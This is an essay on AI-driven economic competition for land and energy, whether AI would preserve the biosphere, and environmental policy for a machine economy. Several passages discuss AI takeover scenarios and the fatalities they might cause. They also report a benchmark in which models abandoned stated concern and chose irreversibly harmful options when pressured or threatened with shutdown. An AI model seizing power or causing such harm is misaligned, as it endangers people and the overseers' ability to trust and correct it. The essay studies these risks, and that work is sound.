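People can't pay for a habitable Earth without an income, and most people's income comes from work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that if AI could do all valuable work and computing power kept growing, wages would reach a ceiling while the economy went on growing. No employer would pay a person more than it cost to have computers do the same job.

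If computers could do 99 times as much work as all people together, workers would receive at most 1 percent of total income. Their share would keep falling towards zero as people built more computers. Most of the rest would go to whoever owned the computers.

A smaller share doesn't have to make workers poorer. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But that zone would need land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if these are scarce, since the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI could help expand the supply of both, and partly because people own the land and would collect the higher rents. The second reason doesn't help tenants, who would have to pay those rents.

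Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are less optimistic. In their model, wages collapse once machines can do every task, and a scarcity of resources such as minerals can make the fall worse. The results differ partly because Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computers, while Korinek and Suh start with workers who already earn more because they have machines to work with. Those workers lose that advantage once machines can work without them.

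An earlier paper, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), directly models competition for land. It treats humans and machines as two populations that work, use resources to maintain themselves, and multiply if they have enough. Output depends on human work, machine work and a fixed resource such as land or energy, and whatever one population uses of that resource is unavailable to the other.

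Supporting more machines means supporting fewer people, unless the machines are productive enough to increase output enough to support more of both. Even then, the fixed resource limits the total number of people and machines, and an economy could also consist only of machines. How much each population gets depends on what it owns at the start and how fast it accumulates more, or on manipulation and force, and machines don't have to be conscious to outcompete people.

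In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, the Darden School of Business describes Korinek's fear as a modern Malthusian catastrophe. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that a growing population would run short of food. In Korinek's version, the growing population is machines, and people run short because they can't afford what the machines are buying.

### A farmer and a solar operator

Suppose a farmer and a solar company want to rent the same hectare. It yields 5 tonnes of wheat a year, which sell for $220 a tonne. Seed, fuel and machinery cost $900, so the farmer can pay at most $200 in rent. Solar panels covering it would supply about 100 kilowatts on average, or 880,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If electricity sells for half a cent per kilowatt-hour more than it costs to produce, the solar company can pay up to $4,400.

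The farmer can match that offer only if wheat rises to about $1,060 a tonne. Someone who lived on wheat alone would eat about 270 kilograms a year, so their yearly food bill would go from about $60 to $290. Most people could pay this, and would to avoid starving, so the price of wheat would rise and enough farmers would keep their land.

The table shows what happens if machines need more electricity than the available land can easily supply and bid up its price.

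| Solar company's profit per kilowatt-hour, before rent | Highest rent it can pay per hectare | Wheat price the farmer needs, per tonne | One person's wheat for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cents | $4,400 | $1,060 | $290 |
| 5 cents | $44,000 | $8,980 | $2,400 |
| 50 cents | $440,000 | $88,180 | $24,000 |

In the last row, a person with a large income from shares could still buy bread, but most of today's workers could not. Growing the wheat indoors wouldn't help, because the lamps would need electricity from the same panels.

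Wages might rise with the price of electricity, since the machines that compete with workers would also cost more to run. But the land that grows one person's wheat could supply about 5.4 kilowatts of electricity day and night, and a leading AI chip uses only one or two. If a machine can do that person's job with much less than 5.4 kilowatts, a high enough price for land will leave the person unable to earn the cost of their food. The cost of building the machine would give the worker some protection, though less as machines became cheaper.

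This competition for farmland is some way off. Solar companies would probably fill deserts before paying this much for good farmland, and other sources of energy, such as fusion, could keep the price of electricity down. The farmer also needs only enough customers who can pay, and they don't all have to be rich. The people at risk are those whose only income is from work.

### Who owns the machines?

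How much people would pay for a habitable Earth depends on how many of them own the economy and what else they could buy. Suppose that limiting the heat from machines would keep the planet cool enough for people but reduce world output by 5 percent. At today's output of about $120 trillion a year, that would be a loss of about $6 trillion a year.

If all eight billion people owned equal shares, each would have an income of $15,000, and the limit would cost each person $750 a year. A place in a sealed habitat would cost about $25 million at Biosphere 2's price. People couldn't afford to live in one, so most would have good reason to support the limit, though they would still have to agree on it.

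Now suppose that 100,000 people own everything, so each has an income of $1.2 billion a year. The limit still costs each of them 5 percent of that income, or $60 million a year, but a place in a sealed habitat costs only $25 million, once. Owners who didn't mind living indoors would save money by letting the planet overheat, even if the habitat's upkeep cost them several million dollars a year.

Narrow ownership would make agreement easier, since 100,000 people could reach one more easily than eight billion. If most of them wanted to walk outside, they could impose the limit, and everyone else would get the cooler planet free. But they would take into account only the losses that mattered to them. They might protect the climate and a few beautiful valleys while covering the world's wheat fields with solar panels. People without property would then have nothing to eat, even though the climate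 was bearable. Some owners would surely pay to prevent this out of concern for others, but people without property would still depend on charity to survive.

Broad ownership might not protect the outdoors forever either. If everyone's income grew by 20 percent a year, the average person would have about $2.5 million a year after 28 years. A place in a sealed habitat would then cost ten years' income, roughly what many people now pay for a house. From then on, people would pay to protect the outdoors only if they wanted it for its own sake. Drupp and colleagues found income elasticities of 0.74 for outdoor recreation and 0.87 for nature's spiritual value. Both are higher than the average for all services but below 1, so people's spending on them would rise more slowly than their income.

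If machines owned the economy, human demand would protect only what people could still afford. Korinek suggests that machines might gain wealth simply by being more patient than people. Suppose people and self-owning AI companies each start with half of all wealth and earn 20 percent a year. The companies reinvest everything, while people spend 5 percent of their wealth each year. People would own about 26 percent of the total after 20 years and 7 percent after 50.

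This couldn't happen while human shareholders owned every company, since whatever a company saved would still belong to them. It could happen only if the law let AI systems own property or owners lost control of what they legally owned. People would then lose more and more of the auctions for land, even though their wealth would still grow by 14 percent a year and nobody would have to steal from them.

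## Would AI systems protect the biosphere for its own sake?

People who can't outbid machines for land might still keep some of it if the machines chose to leave it alone, perhaps because the machines valued living things for their own sake.

### Why an AI might want a living planet

Developers train language models on human writing, much of which treats the loss of a forest or a species as a bad thing. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI is therefore quite likely to have a little kindness towards weaker creatures. People evolved some kindness without anyone designing them to be kind, he points out, while developers deliberately train AI to imitate kind people and to appear kind. But it is easier for an AI to appear kind than to be kind. Humans who value nature have also crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, so an AI with thoroughly human values might not protect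 the biosphere any better.

A curious AI might also find a living planet worth studying. *The Dawn of a Mindful Universe* (Gleiser, 2025) bases its life-centred ethics partly on how rare Earth-like planets seem to be among the trillions of worlds in our galaxy. Nobody knows how rare life is, but lifeless rock is common, so a curious AI would lose more by using up the Earth than by using up Mercury. In *Biospheric AI*, Korecki (2024) says that an AI built to understand nature would try to disturb it as little as possible, as a field researcher does. But researchers also run experiments, and an AI might learn a lot by warming the Earth by 10 °C. It might also decide that frozen seeds and a few nature reserves were enough to study.

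An AI might also preserve the biosphere out of caution, because nobody can bring it back once it is gone. Suppose an AI must give up 1 unit of whatever it values to keep the Earth intact, and it sees a 1-in-1,000 chance of later discovering that the living Earth is worth 10,000 units. Keeping the Earth intact then gains it 9 units on average, even though it will probably never make that discovery. The argument requires an AI that is patient and unsure what it will want later, but not one that has any affection for nature. An AI that was certain it wanted only more computing power would put the chance at zero.

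### The cost of sparing the Earth

Even weak reasons to spare the Earth could be enough if doing so took almost no resources. The Earth intercepts about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output. Machines that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight and lose very little energy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes the argument that AI systems would spare the Earth because it receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he points out that the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, but Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. He would also have to want what he was paying for. Yudkowsky also doubts that people could earn their sunlight through trade.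 A country that is worse at producing everything can still gain from trading, but machines might get more from using the Earth's sunlight themselves than from anything people could make with it.

Yudkowsky is right that machines wouldn't spare humans merely because doing so would take few of their resources. But he is replying to people who think the size of the solar system makes indifferent machines safe, and he doesn't show that machines would be completely indifferent. Christiano thinks they might well care slightly, and that this could be enough for them to spare humans. A trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and people already spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on many causes they hardly care about.

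Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the machines' industrial expansion by less than a month, which is about one sixty-billionth of the five billion years the Sun has left. If AI systems not aligned with human wishes seized power, he thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 70 percent chance that they would have a strong enough motive to do it. He includes motives that don't involve caring about people, such as the hope of a reward from aliens who do. A reader who found the reasoning sensible still put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15 percent. These probabilities are guesses, and no experiment could yet settle the question.

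The half-billionth figure also leaves out waste heat. Collectors inside the Earth's orbit would eventually radiate nearly all the energy they caught. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy from them as it now gets from the Sun, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, that would warm the surface by more than 50 °C. The machines would therefore have to steer their heat away from the Earth too. This would probably still require only a tiny share of the Sun's output, but they would have to keep doing it for as long as people lived here.

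A more serious problem is that machines would have to give up a lot of energy to spare the Earth at first, when they had no industry anywhere else. Forethought's researchers thought robots might use up to 500 times as much energy as people use today. If machines limited themselves to 50 times today's use, their waste heat would warm the Earth by only about 0.6 °C before climate feedbacks, but they would give up 90 percent of the energy they could have had.

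For a patient AI, this would only be a delay. Greenblatt's estimate of a month may be too low for an economy that doubles once a year, since growing from 50 to 500 times today's energy use would take more than three years. But even three years is less than a billionth of the Sun's remaining life. The delay would matter much more to an AI that was impatient or in a race. If every company's output doubled yearly, a company that lost a month would end up about 6 percent smaller than its rivals, and one that lost a year would be half their size. Christiano thinks people are more likely to die because powerful AI systems are fighting each other than because those systems care nothing about people.

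A slight concern for people might not protect the Earth either. Greenblatt points out that an AI that cared only slightly about people might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He expects preserving the Earth to take the most resources, sheltering people to take less, and storing them as software to take the least. An AI that wanted only to keep people alive might choose whichever option took the least. Slight concern is therefore a better reason to expect that some people would survive than that the Earth would stay habitable.

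### What would an AI conserve?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address the hope that AI will preserve people as people preserve nature in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mainly expect AI to end up with strange desires of its own, but they argue that even a humanlike drive to conserve nature would be selective. People campaign to save pandas but ignore the giant earwig. Many would happily get rid of the mosquitoes that spread malaria, and might alter screwworm flies so that their larvae no longer ate living animals. An AI might likewise keep humans but edit out loneliness or music.

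Nobody can predict an AI's tastes in that much detail, but people have treated animals in a similar way. The last known aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died in 1627. People now keep more than a billion cattle, bred for meat, milk and docility.

Christiano instead has in mind an AI that cares what people themselves want. Few people would ask to live under a dome, so such an AI would have a reason to keep the outdoors habitable. Soares doubts that this concern would be specific enough to keep people safe. For example, an AI might grant everyone's wishes literally, and only those who wished most carefully would survive.

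An AI that valued ecosystems might also see people as an obstacle. For example, it might manage 100,000 hectares of wheat on a former marsh, which at 5 tonnes a hectare would feed about 1.8 million people. Flooding the fields would bring back birds, fish and insects, but those people would need food from somewhere else. An AI that valued only ecosystems would flood the fields anyway, while one that valued only people might drain the last marsh in the region to grow more wheat.

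Environmental thinkers have faced the same conflict. *Ecocentrism vs. Anthropocentrism* reports that the philosophers Arne Naess and J. Baird Callicott favoured a drastic fall in the human population. Naess wanted the decline to be slow and voluntary, but an AI with the same goal might not wait for that.

### Does the biosphere need people?

Someone who values the biosphere for its own sake might still have a reason to keep human civilization going. *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* (Jebari and Sandberg, 2022) argues that ecocentrists, who value ecosystems for their own sake, have strong reasons to preserve industrial civilization, because only a technological civilization could extend the biosphere's life as the Sun slowly brightens. Published estimates of how long the biosphere has left vary widely, but the paper takes about 1.2 billion years as a plausible median. One way to extend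 that time would be to put a sunshade between the Earth and the Sun. Sunlight will grow about 9.6 percent stronger over the next billion years, and adding roughly one section 100 metres on each side every year would be enough for the shade to keep up.

Jebari and Sandberg argue that destroying the biosphere would be harder than saving it, in reply to the objection that industry might destroy it long before the Sun does. Life has survived several enormous shocks, they say, and even the worst published scenarios for nuclear winter or climate change wouldn't end it. They compare civilization to chemotherapy for a man with a slow-growing cancer. The treatment might kill him, but he would be rash to rule it out for good.

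The argument supports keeping advanced technology, but not necessarily human control of it. Jebari and Sandberg say only that people are necessary at present, since no machine could yet do the job alone. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Humanity*, Jebari says that people needn't survive for a billion years because machines could take over many of the processes. Jebari and Sandberg still want people to supervise for a long time, since handing control to pre-programmed robots might be irreversible. But once AI could reliably maintain itself and the sunshade, this argument would give it a reason to preserve itself, not humans.

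The biosphere can also survive damage that people could not, so its survival is a poor guide to what people need. After the worst known mass extinction, about 252 million years ago, life took up to 10 million years to recover, which is about 1 percent of the time the biosphere has left. An AI that cared only about how long life lasted could strip the Earth for its own industry, let it recover for 10 million years and still consider the biosphere well protected.

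### How today's models weigh environmental harm

When asked directly, many current models express more concern for the environment than most people do. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models with questions from a German survey, and 19 scored higher than the average German on both emotional concern and beliefs about the environment. But most answered that emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost between €50 and €200, while the German Environment Agency estimates the damage at €300. The models' answers also shifted when the researchers gave them a role, such as chief financial officer, or when the user claimed to have one.

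People's stated concern for nature often disappears when they have to give something up for it, so tests that require AI to make a sacrifice are more informative. In *HarvestBench* (2026), an AI agent can avoid killing animals only by using extra fuel, and its instructions never mention the animals. Four of the models had also taken another animal-welfare test, which ranked them differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, came first of the four on that test but last on *HarvestBench*. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, 2025) compared how six models and 100 Americans completed 30 everyday tasks. The models often differed from the people, and from each other, in how far their choices reflected values such as environmentalism.

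In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) ran the test that comes closest to the pressures of a machine economy. They gave 21 widely available models decisions in which one option would irreversibly harm people, nature or AI for a short-term gain, and another would benefit all three. They increased the pressure in six steps, for example by telling the model to treat one measure as its only goal or by threatening to shut it down. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, never chose the harmful option. The worst model chose it about 93 percent of the time, averaged over the six steps.

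Northen and Wang conclude that most models voice concern but abandon it under pressure. That is plausible, but they got usable ratings of stated concern from only 11 models, and six of those showed a clear gap between what they said and what they chose. They also warn that AI wrote the scenarios and that they used Claude models throughout the project, which might have favoured other Claude models. They tested each model only once.

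The results for Qwen3-30B, a small Chinese model, are more reliable because Northen and Wang compared it with retrained copies. Without pressure, the original model never chose the harmful option in the 22 irreversible scenarios. Under the greatest pressure, it chose that option in 17. A copy given a little extra training on texts about outcomes that benefit people, nature and AI together chose it in only one. A copy trained more intensively chose it in seven, as did the lightly trained copy when it could reason in writing first.

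Instructions had an even larger effect than pressure. When Northen and Wang told the original model to talk warmly about sustainability but base its decisions on the business figures, it chose the harmful option in 20 of the 22 scenarios without any other pressure. The lightly trained copy did so in two. So training can make concern for nature harder to override, at least in a small model. But we can't tell from these tests what a far more capable AI would do if it no longer took instructions from people.

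### Giving AI ecological aims

Developers could try to design AI systems to care about nature. Owe and Baum's *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence* found that only 11 of 84 older sets of AI principles mentioned sustainability, and only five of those valued nonhuman life or ecosystems for their own sake. Some companies have since gone further. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to respect what they inherit and can't replace, including in the natural world. But this guidance is general and doesn't specify how much output an AI should give up to save a river.

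Owe and Baum want AI developers to value more than human benefit and to consider the distant future. They argue that this would affect what gets protected, because some species could die out with little effect on people. An AI with purely human-centred aims would have little reason to save them.

Korecki proposes a rule that AI should not harm the biosphere, because people depend on it and he assumes that AI should not harm people. This argument for protecting nature works even if only people matter. But damage to nature doesn't always harm people, as Owe and Baum's example shows, so the argument covers less of nature than Korecki suggests.

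He also suggests tying an AI's body to natural cycles, so that it would suffer if they failed. This would recreate by design the shared interest that Lovelock expected to arise by itself. It might work for a while, but a capable AI could replace the vulnerable parts, and a rival company could leave them out. The AI might also depend on something that people don't. If it needed healthy soil fungi, for example, that need would give it no reason to keep the air cool enough for humans.

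Korecki acknowledges the worry that an AI devoted to the biosphere might kill people because they damage it. He answers that people are part of the biosphere, so harming them would harm it too. This isn't very reassuring, because he also says that death is a normal part of nature's cycles and defines harm roughly as a large fall in the number of living things that nature can support. By that standard, removing humans and their farms might count as an improvement.

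Developers could reduce this danger by giving AI a limit to respect instead of a quantity to maximize. An AI required to keep the outdoors survivable for billions of people could protect marshes, but not by starving anyone. Northen and Wang similarly always include human welfare among the things their models should value.

Even so, the AI would have to choose when people and nature needed different things. Northen and Wang also tested two of their retrained models on 64 scenarios in which helping people, nature or AI meant harming one of the others. Without any pressure, both models chose an option the researchers classed as harmful about 31 percent of the time. Northen and Wang haven't yet worked out whether the models tended to harm people, nature or AI.

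## What rules could keep the Earth habitable?

A law against poisoning rivers applies to a factory regardless of its machines' goals. Rules could therefore protect people even if machines didn't need nature and their owners were willing to live indoors. But each rule has to fit the cause of the damage. A pollution tax, for example, does little for someone who can't afford food. The table matches the main problems with rules that could address them.

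| Problem | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Polluters don't pay for the harm they do | A tax on each unit of pollution |
| Harm rises steeply past some point, or nobody can undo it | A cap on pollution, or a minimum amount of nature to keep |
| An operator owns too little to pay for the harm | Compulsory insurance or a deposit |
| Machines can outbid people for land and energy | Human shares in AI companies, and land and energy reserved for people |
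| Nobody can go to court for a river or for future people | Public trusts and legal rights for ecosystems |
| Countries relax their rules to attract industry | A treaty with trade penalties |

### Taxes and caps

In the lake example, each barrel of waste does $60 of damage, and the best total is 40 barrels a day. The government could charge the operator $60 a barrel, the kind of tax the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920. It could instead cap dumping at 40 barrels a day and, if there were several factories, let them trade permits. If the government knows all the costs, both rules have the same result.

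A tax and a cap on pollution have different results when the government doesn't know how much the operator saves by polluting. A tax fixes the price of polluting and leaves the amount uncertain, while a cap does the reverse. Martin Weitzman worked out how to tell which is better in 1974, and *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) restates the test.

Suppose dumping the first barrel in the lake saves the operator either about $120 or about $80, with equal chances, and each further barrel saves a dollar less than the last. Under a tax of $60 a barrel, the operator dumps 60 barrels in the first case and 20 in the second. Those are the best amounts if every barrel does $60 of damage, and a cap of 40 would be off by 20 barrels either way. But if the lake can absorb 20 barrels harmlessly and each barrel after that does $3 more damage than the last, the best amounts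 are 45 and 35. A cap of 40 is then off by only 5 barrels, while the tax is off by 15.

| Damage from each barrel | Average daily loss with a $60 tax | Average daily loss with a cap of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Always $60 | $0 | $200 |
| $3 more than the last | $450 | $50 |

In general, the advantage of the tax over the cap is

Δ = v(c − b) / 2c²

- Δ is in dollars a day, and a negative number means that the cap is better.
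- v is the variance of the saving, a measure of the government's uncertainty. Here it is 20², or 400.
- b is how much more damage each barrel does than the last.
- c is how much less each barrel saves than the last, which is $1 here.

The tax is therefore better when b is smaller than c, and the cap is better when b is larger.

Most economists who apply this test to carbon dioxide favour a tax. Weitzman explains that the damage comes from all the carbon dioxide in the air, and five or ten years of emissions are a tiny fraction of that, so the harm from each extra tonne hardly changes in that time. A fast-growing machine economy would break this assumption. If emissions doubled every year, five years of them would equal 31 years at today's rate.

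Growth also strengthens the case for caps by making c smaller. If robots built 31 more factories beside the lake, the 32 factories together would have to dump 32 more barrels before the saving per barrel fell by a dollar. That would lower c from 1 to about 0.03, so a cap would be better even if each barrel did only 10 cents more damage than the last.

Steep damage strengthens the case for a cap, but perhaps by less than we might expect. Pizer (2003) simulated a world in which 3 °C of warming costs 1.3 percent of output and 6 °C costs about 45 percent, in *Climate Change Catastrophes*. Even then, the best cap never did more than 10 percent better than the best tax. A cap limits emissions, but nobody knows exactly how much warming those emissions will cause. If we also don't know where the damage becomes steep, the cap's advantage shrinks further. Pizer concludes that avoiding a catastrophe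 matters much more than finding the most efficient way to do it.

Pizer compares the best possible tax with the best possible cap, so the result doesn't show how a badly outdated tax would perform. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, also points out that Weitzman's test requires probabilities for costs and damages, and doubts that anyone can supply them for the climate.

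New technology also complicates the choice between carbon taxes and caps. *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (2018) challenges the usual preference for taxes, partly because an invention that makes cutting emissions cheaper stays useful for years and so changes the expected future damage. Weber and Neuhoff (2010) found that as firms get better at innovating, the best cap always becomes tighter, while the best controls on the carbon price sometimes become looser. AI would presumably make firms much better at innovating.

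Weitzman notes that combining a tax with upper and lower limits on pollution is better than using either rule alone. *Smart Cap* (Karp and Traeger, 2021) proposes a cap that adjusts automatically, using the price of permits to indicate how much it costs to cut pollution. That could work well while pollution stays below the level that endangers people. Above that level, a high permit price would show only that machines would pay a lot to pollute, which wouldn't justify allowing it.

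### Why a tax set for human firms could be too low

A tax that works for human owners may be too low for machines that don't share the damage. Suppose the factory's owner also uses the lake and bears half the damage. A tax of $30 a barrel is then enough to limit dumping to 40 barrels, because the owner already takes the other $30 of damage per barrel into account. If machines that have no use for the lake take over the factory and the tax stays at $30, they dump 70 barrels.

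Growth would make a fixed tax much less effective. Suppose the lake that can absorb 20 barrels has one factory, which pays a tax of $60 a barrel and dumps 40 barrels. If the number of factories doubles every year, there are 32 after five years. At the same tax, each still dumps 40 barrels, for a total of 1,280. The best total is only about 53, which would require a tax of about $98. Keeping the tax at $60 would therefore lead to about 24 times the best total, while keeping the old cap of 40 barrels for the whole lake would result in close to the best total.

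High interest rates could also lead a government to set the tax too low. Officials usually count future damage at less than its full value, because money invested today would grow in the meantime. At 3 percent interest, $60 of damage in 20 years counts as about $33 today. At the 21 percent that might accompany very fast growth, it counts as $1.33. Officials could offset this by raising the value they put on nature as people got richer, but they would have to do so deliberately.

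Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, found the same problem in a model of an economy that heats the planet directly. If firms never learned to produce more with less heat, waste heat would reduce output per person by 1.5 percent in 2100, 39 percent in 2200 and 86 percent in 2300. These losses come so late that, with typical discount rates, they make little difference to welfare as economists measure it today. The model assumes growth of about 2 percent a year, so a faster-growing machine economy could reach the same losses much sooner.

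### Limits in physical units

Strong sustainability requires limits that nobody may exceed at any price. In 1952 the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a "safe minimum standard" of keeping enough of a species or habitat for it to recover. Richard Bishop later added an exception for when the cost would be unacceptably high.

That exception is dangerous in a fast-growing economy because the cost of leaving a forest alone could keep rising until somebody called it unacceptable. A standard meant to keep people alive should not include that exception.

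*Too big to fail* (Ranger, Philip and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating the most important forests, reefs and river basins like the largest banks, which regulators watch closely because their failure could damage the whole economy. The paper estimates that more than $5 trillion of yearly output in over 130 countries depends directly on rain that forests help to supply. This is a good way to get finance ministries' attention today. But a machine economy might not depend on that rain, so the list of protected systems would have to be based on what people need.

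A government would also need several limits at once. If it capped only emissions, machines could switch to solar panels and cover farmland with them. If it protected farmland too, they could switch to fusion, which adds more heat. Water would need its own limit, such as a minimum flow for each river.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes caps on energy and materials, including limits on data centres' energy use and on computing itself. Limits on data centres alone would not cover construction and machinery, which would make up far more of a machine economy.

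### How a heat cap might work

A treaty could limit the heat from machines to 200 terawatts, ten times the energy people use today. Averaged over the Earth's surface, that is about 0.4 watts per square metre. That much heat would warm the planet by roughly 0.1 °C, or 0.3 °C with climate feedbacks.

The treaty would have to count each energy source by the new heat it adds, so fusion would count in full and wind hardly at all. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, a square kilometre of solar panels would add about 85 megawatts of heat on pale desert sand but little or none on dark ground.

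Inspectors could meter fuel and reactors, and satellites could measure solar panels and spot hidden power stations by their infrared glow. Checking the worldwide total would be harder, since even estimates of today's waste heat differ. Curtis and Lugauer use a figure of about 0.1 watts per square metre, more than twice Balbi and Lingam's.

A cap on waste heat would control warming more directly than a cap on carbon dioxide. Pizer's objection was partly that nobody knows how much of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the air, and waste heat doesn't build up in that way. The strength of climate feedbacks would still be uncertain.

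Governments could divide the cap among companies according to past use, but this would reward the companies that grew fastest before the treaty. They could instead divide it equally among all eight billion people, giving each person 25 kilowatts, ten times today's average use. People could lease their unused share to machine companies. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, someone who used today's average would earn about $2,000 a year. The cap would then protect the climate and give people something of value to machine companies.

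A post on an online forum, *Could waste heat become an environment problem in the future (centuries)?*, argues that countries would probably ignore a limit on energy use because it would limit development itself, whereas they can cut carbon emissions and still grow by switching to clean energy. A limit on heat would be somewhat less restrictive, because companies could use energy more efficiently, choose energy sources that add less heat or move into orbit. In Curtis and Lugauer's model, growth can continue indefinitely as long as technology keeps reducing the heat per unit of output. But in the long run the economy can't grow faster than that technology improves, and a country competing with others might not accept this.

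### Ownership and legal rights

Heat permits would help people only while they kept them. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen soon controlled much of the country's industry. Governments that gave everyone shares in AI companies might have to forbid people to sell them.

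Alaska has done better with a fund that invests part of the state's oil income and pays nearly every resident a dividend. In most recent years the dividend has been between $1,000 and $2,000. The state's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, which politicians have repeatedly cut to pay for other things. A fund that owned shares in AI companies would need protection for both its capital and its dividend.

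An income may not be enough if machines bid up the price of food, so governments could also reserve land and energy for people. China already has a rule to keep at least 120 million hectares of arable land. It has stayed above that limit, but some local officials have built on good fields and replaced them with poor ones. Governments should therefore specify how much food the reserved land must be able to grow, as well as its area. Cropland covers only about a tenth of the world's land, so machines could still use much of the rest.

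A public trust goes further by limiting what the government itself may do with a resource. In 1983 California's highest court ruled that the state had to consider the public's interest in Mono Lake, which was shrinking because Los Angeles took water from the streams that fed it. After more than a decade of further argument, regulators cut the city's share in 1994 so that the lake could refill. The lake stopped shrinking and rose, but thirty years later it was still more than two metres below the target.

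Some countries give ecosystems legal rights. Ecuador's 2008 constitution lets anyone go to court on behalf of nature, and in 2021 its Constitutional Court used this to stop mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest. Elsewhere the results have been weaker. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with two human guardians, but a power company still diverts some of its headwaters under older rights. An Indian court made the Ganges a legal person, but the country's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months.

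Ecosystem rights are useful because nobody has to prove that damage to an ecosystem harmed a particular person. But they work only if companies and governments obey judges. They also can't replace limits based on human needs, because a river's right to flow isn't the same as people's right to drink from it.

Governments could require AI agents that own very little to buy insurance or post a deposit before starting work. In the lake example, the agent with $600 dumps everything because a court can't take more than that. If an insurer had to cover all the damage and could see how much the agent dumped, it would charge about $60 a barrel, and the agent would stop at 40 barrels. A deposit would work too, but governments must keep the amount up to date. The minimum deposit for a drilling lease on American federal land stayed at $10,000 from 1960 until 2024, when the government raised it to $150,000.

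Insurance suits local damage such as a polluted lake, but no insurer could cover the worst risks, so those need caps.

### Should growth itself slow down?

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, warns that the harm from pollution rises faster than pollution itself. Very fast growth in energy use could therefore bring even faster growth in damage and, if nobody made polluters pay, a "climate hellscape". Korinek calls for making the economy pay its full costs rather than for ending growth, and hopes that AI will speed up clean technologies such as fusion.

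O'Neill and colleagues want rich countries to stop pursuing growth. They argue that an AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth may learn to pursue it too, in ways that harm people. They want AI to aim for enough of several things, such as food, health and a stable climate, without maximizing any of them. They propose resource caps, environmental taxes, guaranteed jobs and limits on wealth. They also want AI companies to become not-for-profit or publicly owned, and favour AI tools over agents that act on their own.

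The caps are the most convincing part of this programme, because they would limit damage whether or not anyone gave up on growth. Changing who owns the companies might do less, since OpenAI began as a non-profit and still joined the race to build more powerful AI.

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, made an earlier and gloomier argument. Pueyo imagines AI that serves the market perfectly, in a world where governments hardly interfere. The companies that grow fastest are those that keep the most money to reinvest:

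money kept = output − wages − payments to owners − wear and tear − taxes

Competition then favours companies that pay less to workers, governments and even their shareholders. A company with no human owners could outgrow one that paid dividends. Eventually, companies would produce mainly for each other, and the rich would be no safer than anyone else. Pueyo finds some hope in this, because it gives rich people a reason to support change.

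The argument is strongest where companies can escape the law. If every company had to pay the same dividend to people, none would be at a disadvantage. But a single country without the rule could attract the fastest-growing companies. Pueyo doubts that such rules would hold and would rather change what makes companies succeed. For example, customers and governments could favour companies that score well on their treatment of people and nature. This would require human customers, or governments that still served people.

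People who favour growth reply that AI and wealth make protection easier to afford. Removing 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, at $100 a tonne, would cost $4 trillion, which is about 3 percent of today's world output but would be 0.3 percent in an economy ten times as large. AI could also reduce emissions directly. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy emissions by about 5 percent in 2035, several times what data centres would emit. Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated that using AI in electricity, food and transport could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035.

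These savings are possible but not automatic. O'Neill and colleagues report that over 80 percent of studies see AI's effect on the environment as positive, but most examine particular uses of AI and leave out the effect of faster economic growth. If emissions doubled every year, growth would cancel a 5 percent saving in about four weeks. Wealth makes environmental protection easier to afford, but someone still has to charge polluters.

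### What made the Montreal Protocol work?

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, shows that countries can enforce a global limit. It has ended 99 percent of the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The WMO (2026), the United Nations' weather agency, reports that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was one of the least severe in over two decades. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million from 1990 to 2010.

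The treaty's first limits were modest, but countries met regularly and tightened them as the science and the substitutes improved. The OECD also credits the treaty's financing and its procedures for dealing with violations. China and India probably would not have joined if rich countries hadn't paid poorer ones to switch chemicals. Trade restrictions gave countries another reason to join. Negotiators also fought over trade when defining a country's use, one of them recalls in an interview published by ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomats. Europeans wanted to limit only production, which would have let them supply their own market by cutting exports.

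Some of these conditions would hold for a machine economy, at least at first.

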